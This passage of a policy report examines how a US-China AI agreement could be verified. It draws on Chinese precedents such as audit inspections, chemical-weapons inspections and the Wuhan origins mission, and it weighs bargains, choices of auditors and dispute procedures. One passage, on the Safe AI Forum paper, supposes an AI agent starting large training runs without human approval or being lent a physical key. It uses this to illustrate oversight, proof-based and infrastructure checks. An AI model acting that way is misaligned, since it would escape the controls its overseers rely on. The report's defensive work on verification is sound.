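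China has wanted inspectors at some sites, such as those where the Japanese army abandoned chemical weapons in 1945. The army left hundreds of thousands of chemical munitions in China, most of them buried at Haerbaling in the north-east. In August 2003 mustard gas from abandoned drums killed one person and injured more than 40 in the city of Qiqihar. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 1999 agreement between the two governments, Japan pays for the excavation and destruction and supplies the experts and equipment, while China provides access and security. China also escorts the Japanese specialists and the OPCW inspectors who verify what the teams recover and destroy.

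Japan was due to finish destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China by 2007. The parties moved the deadline to 2012 and then to 2022, and the current plan for the Haerbaling site runs to 2027. International inspectors can document the delay but have no power to speed up the work. China still benefits from their presence because they hold Japan to its promises.

### The mission to Wuhan

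In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), including China, asked it to help find the origin of the virus that causes Covid-19. The WHO cannot enter a country without permission, so it negotiated with Beijing, and that summer they agreed on a joint study in which Chinese scientists would do the early research and foreign experts would build on it.

The foreign team reached Wuhan on 14 January 2021, after a delay over permits that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, publicly criticised. It spent the first two weeks in quarantine and had about two more weeks for visits. Seventeen foreign experts worked with 17 Chinese ones. They visited hospitals, the Huanan market and, for about three and a half hours, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses.

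The members wanted anonymised records for 174 patients who had fallen ill in December 2019. They received summaries and analyses instead, according to Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team. The joint report in March called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros replied that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory question needed more work. The team's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had accepted a discussion of the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. A host that helps to write the findings of any inspection can limit them in this way.

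In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase of its inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, which would include audits of laboratories in the Wuhan area. Zeng Yixin, China's deputy health minister, rejected the plan, calling it arrogant towards science. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not provided hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about the laboratories' work and safety.

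China's refusal hurt its reputation somewhat, but it lost no markets or legal rights. If anything, China was the one applying pressure. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, and within months China imposed tariffs on Australian barley and wine, although Beijing gave trade reasons for them.

### How close do these cases come to an AI company?

The terms differed most in what the visitors could take away and in what a refusal would have cost.

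| | Audit firms | Buyers of American goods | Chemical sites | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' employer | An American regulator | The US government | An international agency | Various institutes; the WHO convened them |
| Where they worked | Hong Kong at first, later also Shanghai | The buyer's premises | Declared plants and weapons sites | Hospitals, a market, laboratories |
| Who else was present | Chinese regulators, at interviews | Usually Chinese Commerce Ministry officials | Chinese escorts | Chinese scientists and officials |
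| What they could copy | Work papers, as needed | Not public | Agreed records, photographs and samples | Mostly summaries |
| Cost of refusing | Loss of American listings | Loss of American technology | Breach of a treaty; trade limits for those outside it | Criticism |

The PCAOB's audit inspections most resemble the compromise in which Chinese auditors would examine a Chinese AI company and American inspectors would examine the auditors' work. The auditors' working papers might list the training runs they had tested and the evidence they had relied on, without including the code. Beijing has already accepted an arrangement like this for state-owned companies. However, PCAOB inspectors look at accounts for a year that has ended, so taking nine weeks does no harm, whereas an AI company could complete a banned training run in that time. There are also no standards for auditing AI research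 comparable to the detailed ones that financial auditors use.

Visits to buyers more closely resemble an inspection to count chips. They show that Beijing can tolerate American officials inspecting particular machines, and that its cooperation can improve within weeks. But those machines were American exports, which the buyers wanted more of and Washington could withhold. Washington can't withhold Chinese-made chips, which may be the ones that most concern an American inspector.

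Routine visits to declared data centres might work like chemical inspections, with a mixed international staff, a fixed length of stay and Chinese escorts. China seems comfortable with chemical inspections, but it has never faced a challenge inspection, so its behaviour at declared plants is weak evidence of what it would do if inspectors asked to see a secret site.

Whole-lab inspection looks most like the Wuhan mission, the least encouraging of the four precedents. The foreign experts failed to get the original research records they wanted, on a question whose answer might have embarrassed the Chinese state. It is hard to tell whether China refused because the records were so sensitive or because refusing carried so little penalty. In the audit dispute, Beijing called the papers state secrets for a decade, then handed them over when $1.5 trillion was at stake, so its first refusal is not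 always final. But nobody has tested whether a penalty of that size would persuade China to open the files of a research laboratory.

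## What bargain could make inspection acceptable to both?

Washington got its inspectors into Chinese accounting firms by threatening to delist Chinese companies, and an AI agreement would need a comparably strong incentive. Inspection alone only burdens the host, because it takes up engineers' time, exposes secrets and may reveal cheating. Neither government has said publicly what it would want in return for accepting inspection, so the proposed bargains come from researchers and commentators, most of them American.

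The value of a deal to each side also affects how much inspection it needs. Suppose a government would gain B by cheating unnoticed and lose P if inspectors caught it, which they would do with probability q. On average, cheating would bring it (1 − q)B − qP, so it does better to keep the deal when

q > B / (B + P).

If a country would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching a violation to deter it. If it would lose nine times as much, any chance above 10% is enough. Ending a deal's benefits when someone breaks it adds to that loss, so such a deal can work with less intrusive visits.

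Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. By the inequality above, that depends on B staying modest. A leader who believed that a few months of secret research would settle the contest permanently would estimate B as too high for any trade benefit to offset.

| Bargain | China | United States | Who could block it |
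|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of trade restrictions | Keeps access to American technology; accepts limits and inspectors | Gets a slowdown that binds China; accepts the same limits and inspectors | Beijing, by retaliating |
| Chip sales in return for inspection | Gets more chips; reveals how many it has | Gets revenue and a reliable count; loses some of its hardware lead | Congress; Beijing, if it prefers Chinese chips |
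| A longer American lead first | Gets joint guidelines; falls further behind meanwhile | Gets time and leverage; loses chip sales | Beijing; American chip sellers |
| Plan A | Gets published algorithms and a larger share of chips; gives up secrecy | Gets a view of Chinese research; gives up secrecy and most of its lead | American companies and Congress; Beijing, if it expects to catch up anyway |

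### The threat of trade restrictions

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib take a harder line than in their earlier proposal for a joint laboratory. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

Computing power is the obvious thing to restrict, and Washington has already started. Days before Trump left for Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule also added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in South-East Asia, where the risk of chips leaking to China is high. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, the Treasury and the National Security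 Council wrote and directed the rule. Bessent also speaks for the AI dialogue, so his Treasury could link chip controls to it. It has not done so in public. The summit left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Rhodium Group estimates how far American computing power would exceed what Chinese firms can use under two policies.

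| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade access to American computing | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If total American computing power is the same under both policies, strict controls would reduce Chinese firms' computing power in 2030 by about 70% if China's chip factories improve slowly and 40% if they improve quickly. The threat of strict controls therefore weakens as the factories improve, and carrying it out would give China more reason to improve them.

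Beijing has threats of its own. In 2025 Washington reversed its ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* read the reversal partly as an admission that Chinese pressure works, whether through licences for critical raw materials or antitrust investigations. The group now expects Washington to follow a muddled path between the two policies, partly for fear of retaliation.

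Some in Beijing may doubt that any such deal is safe for the weaker party. A columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that, even after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took more than ten years to reach nuclear cooperation. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

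A threat can secure a deal only if Beijing believes Washington will withdraw it afterwards. The delisting law met this condition because it penalised one specific act, and the penalty ended once inspectors had the access they wanted. Chip controls would be harder to trade for inspections, because many of their supporters want to keep China behind, and inspections would not change that goal.

### Chips for access

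Washington could offer chips instead of withholding them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) suggests selling China only chips about as good as the best it mass-produces, and capping the number so that the United States keeps roughly eight or nine times as much computing power as China. In April the paper put the actual ratio at between 9 and 12 to 1. Rhodium's ratios are lower, probably because they include computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to allow sales only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1.

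The commentary does not propose inspections in return, but a ratio rule would work much better with them because Washington has to know how many chips China has. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 ranged from 200,000 (the Trump administration) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis).

Suppose the United States has 18 million H100-equivalents and insists on a ratio of 9 to 1, so China may have up to 2 million. If American analysts think China has between 1.2 million and 2 million, a cautious official will assume the higher figure and approve no chip sales. If inspectors then count 1.5 million, the official can approve another 500,000. China would gain from the count only if it had fewer chips than Washington feared, but refusing inspection would suggest that it had more.

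A fixed ratio would also commit China to second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. The two governments could let the ratio shrink after each year in which inspectors found no violations, but an American administration would have to approve each reduction and might have changed its mind by then.

Some in Washington would object to the sales themselves. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* proposes banning all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Trump has also reduced the leverage such sales offer by approving sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025 without a public commitment on AI in return. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, called such exports "possibly decisive in the AI race", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

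### A longer lead first

The Institute for Progress wants the United States to strengthen its position before negotiating limits. Seven of its 23 recommendations are meant to extend the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection for model weights, and more electricity and data centres. It expects a longer lead to give the United States more time and leverage to deal with automated research. It also recommends using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI and to prepare verification measures.

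Chinese negotiators would read all 23. They would be discussing joint guidelines with a government working to keep China behind, and that would confirm what Beijing already suspects about American calls for a slowdown.

The Institute for Progress's definition of pacing is easier for both governments to accept. Governments would agree which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety research or into applying the AI they already had. No company would have to slow down before crossing a threshold, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

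Since American companies are ahead, they would probably reach a threshold first, and Chinese companies could close some of the gap while the American ones waited. This would partly ease the fear of coming second. But auditors would have to determine how advanced a company's secret internal research was, which is much harder than counting its chips.

### What Plan A offers China

Plan A offers China the most generous terms. American companies would have to publish their research, so Chinese companies could catch up on algorithms. China's share of the world's computing power would more than double by 2040, while the American share would fall by more than half.

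China may not think it needs a deal. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan put the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and noted that China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. The critic suggested that a rising power might not believe such a gap justified one of the most invasive deals in history. A member of the project conceded that this would significantly weaken the argument that China would want a deal. But he added that it would give the United States more reason to want one, since the country falling behind usually has more to gain. On this view, the best time for a deal is when neither country is sure it will win.

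China would also have to accept a ban on new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish such models. American voters might object to the monitoring, since the critic says the plan would let governments read most of what passes through AI data centres. At most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve customers under a full guarantee that nobody stores their questions, while up to 100 billion could run without one. The project member replied that Plan A would still work without the ban on open models and with far more private computing. Both concessions would make the deal easier to sign but would reduce what auditors could see.

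### Who should the auditors be?

Each government would probably trust its own officials most as inspectors, and they would have the strongest motive to find a violation. But the host would also suspect them most of spying. It isn't clear which officials would do the job, because neither government has one institution that combines model testing, security authority and diplomacy, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

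An international agency would look less like a rival's intelligence service, and China is already used to working with the IAEA, which inspects Chinese nuclear sites alongside two Chinese government bodies. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites this arrangement as a useful precedent for AI, though a limited one, since China chooses which sites to offer for inspection. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects that international organisations may lose influence over AI while Washington dismisses global governance, and that the hardest problems will need both powers' direct involvement.

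Inspectors from neutral countries are a third possibility, and China has some experience with them. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, the American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as inspectors, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Teams drawn equally from the two pairs watched five ports of entry on each side to check that neither army was bringing in extra troops or new weapons. The two pairs often disagreed, which left the teams evenly split. The UN Command complained that the Polish and Czechoslovak members were obstructing inspections in the North, and in 1956 it ended inspections in the South. An AI agreement that let each side nominate its own neutrals could deadlock in the same way.

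A joint team of Americans and Chinese would at least see the same evidence. But if its members had to agree on every word of a report, the host country's half could weaken the findings, as seems to have happened in Wuhan. Letting each half publish its own account of an agreed set of measurements would be safer.

Companies employ most of the experts who could serve as auditors, but getting them to audit each other may be difficult even within one country. Anthropic and OpenAI discussed stress-testing each other's public models earlier this year but only "nearly agreed" to do it, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Both companies are American and subject to the same law, and the models were already on sale.

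The two governments could use different auditors for different jobs. Counting chips requires little secret knowledge, and IAPS already lists accredited private auditors among those who could check exported chips. Auditors from neutral countries might read disputed files, because their governments would have less use for the contents. The rival country's experts could help choose the samples and questions without seeing the files. Self-reporting by each country would be the least intrusive arrangement, but the United Nations' scientific advisers warn that it does not replace outside verification.

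### Who decides when auditors report a violation?

In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on "continual learning", in which a model keeps learning new skills while people are using it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because nobody could test the model's later abilities in advance. The US president phones Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, Plan A expects governments to ban whatever most countries consider unsafe, with each country's view "weighted by bargaining clout".

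The critic of the AI Futures Project objects that an agreement should narrow what governments can fight about, and asks whether the plan is to hold a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The project member says he would gladly adopt a better procedure. The critic doubts one exists, because any rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want a third country to cast the deciding vote.

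The critic offers the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a better model. A WTO ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it, so the loser can't block it. MIRI's draft treaty instead requires the accused to consent to a finding. But even under the WTO's rules, a powerful country can disable a procedure it dislikes. The United States refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few left to hear cases.

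Without a judge, a dispute can last for years. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States said it broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, while the Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft. The joint commission set up under the treaty could discuss the complaint but not rule on it, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation only in 1989. The delay did limited harm because a radar takes years to build, but an AI company could train several generations of models in six years.

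The UN Security Council can't settle the matter either, because Washington and Beijing each have a veto there. Technical work on verification rarely covers what happens after a violation is detected. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis ends at detection and that it leaves open how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

The two countries could make up for the lack of a judge by agreeing on the consequences in advance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust. Auditors might then report only a fact, such as 2,000 chips missing from a site, and a treaty could require a fixed response, such as a follow-up visit within three days.

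Trade would add another possible penalty. If the United States delivered chips every quarter in return for inspections, it could withhold the next shipment without a vote, and China could do the same with exports of raw materials. Losing a shipment does much less damage than losing data centres, so a government would be more willing to impose this penalty. It works for missing chips, but less well for a disputed experiment, because somebody still has to decide whether the research was banned.

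### A paper by Chinese and Western researchers

Scholars from China, the United States and Britain have already done some of the groundwork together. The Safe AI Forum's paper of 24 November has twelve authors, including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, and Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from American and British universities. Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together and the limits of doing so. They do not speak for either government, but their work shows that specialists on both sides can at least agree on how to frame the problem.

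They start from the premise that governments have to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check. They then discuss three complementary ways of checking it, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Many methods that other researchers have proposed fit these categories. Inspectors and interviews are forms of oversight, zero-knowledge proofs are the clearest example of proof, and network taps and jointly verified data centres are infrastructure.

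The goal of keeping people in charge of AI research is too vague to audit, but a treaty could turn it into the claim that no AI agent started a training run above a certain size last month without a named person's approval. Under oversight, an inspector would read the approvals and question the people who gave them. For a proof, the company would run an agreed program on its private logs and send back a verifiable yes or no. Infrastructure could stop the cluster from starting a large job until a person had used a physical key. Each method has a different weakness, since staff can lie, logs can be incomplete and someone can lend an AI agent the key. There is good reason to combine them, because a cheat would then have to beat all three.

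Shih and colleagues say practical arrangements will need contact with public authorities and industry, as well as further research and testing. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. This would help prepare for more capable AI, which may require more ambitious measures.

### Smaller first steps

Many specialists would begin with steps short of a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible at present and proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safeguards. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds an exchange of testing methods. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, likewise argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. These steps are easy to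 accept because neither country has to admit inspectors, but they would do little to show whether inspection could work.

Joint research on verification would do more. Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification mechanisms and shared protocols are among the areas of AI safety best suited to cooperation between rivals. Both countries would eventually have to trust the equipment, and engineers who helped design a network tap would be less likely to suspect a back door in it. The main drawback is that the engineers would also learn the tap's weak points.

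The Institute for Progress wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, test hardware and coordinate the construction of a verifiable data centre. It also wants prizes for good designs. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, presents these measures as worth taking even if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. But if American engineers do all the work, Beijing will have good reason to distrust the result. The proposed work on verification through the bilateral dialogue should therefore begin before the designs are fixed.

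The next step could be a trial like the American and Soviet nuclear experiments of 1988, at a harmless site such as a university cluster used for weather forecasting. The host could secretly plant violations for the visitors to find, such as a missing rack or a training run disguised as a forecast. If the host planted 30 violations and the visitors found them all, both governments could be about 95% confident that the method misses fewer than one in ten of that kind, since a method that missed one in ten would find all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). Similarly, 60 days with no violations and no false alarms would suggest a false-alarm rate below 5% a day.

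Such a trial would cost little, expose few secrets, and give the two governments practice in handling a disagreement when nothing important depended on the answer. However, it would make the inspectors seem better at detecting cheating than they are, because a host would be foolish to reveal its best methods in an exercise.

A modest first treaty might then cover only what the trials had shown could be checked. War on the Rocks draws this lesson from the test-ban talks of 1963. Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered two or three, so they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where enforcement would have required inspections. For AI, War on the Rocks considers the computing used in training the simplest thing to limit. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two countries moved their testing underground and set off more than a thousand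 further explosions. If an AI treaty covered only large training runs, companies would have a similar reason to move their research into smaller experiments that the treaty didn't cover.
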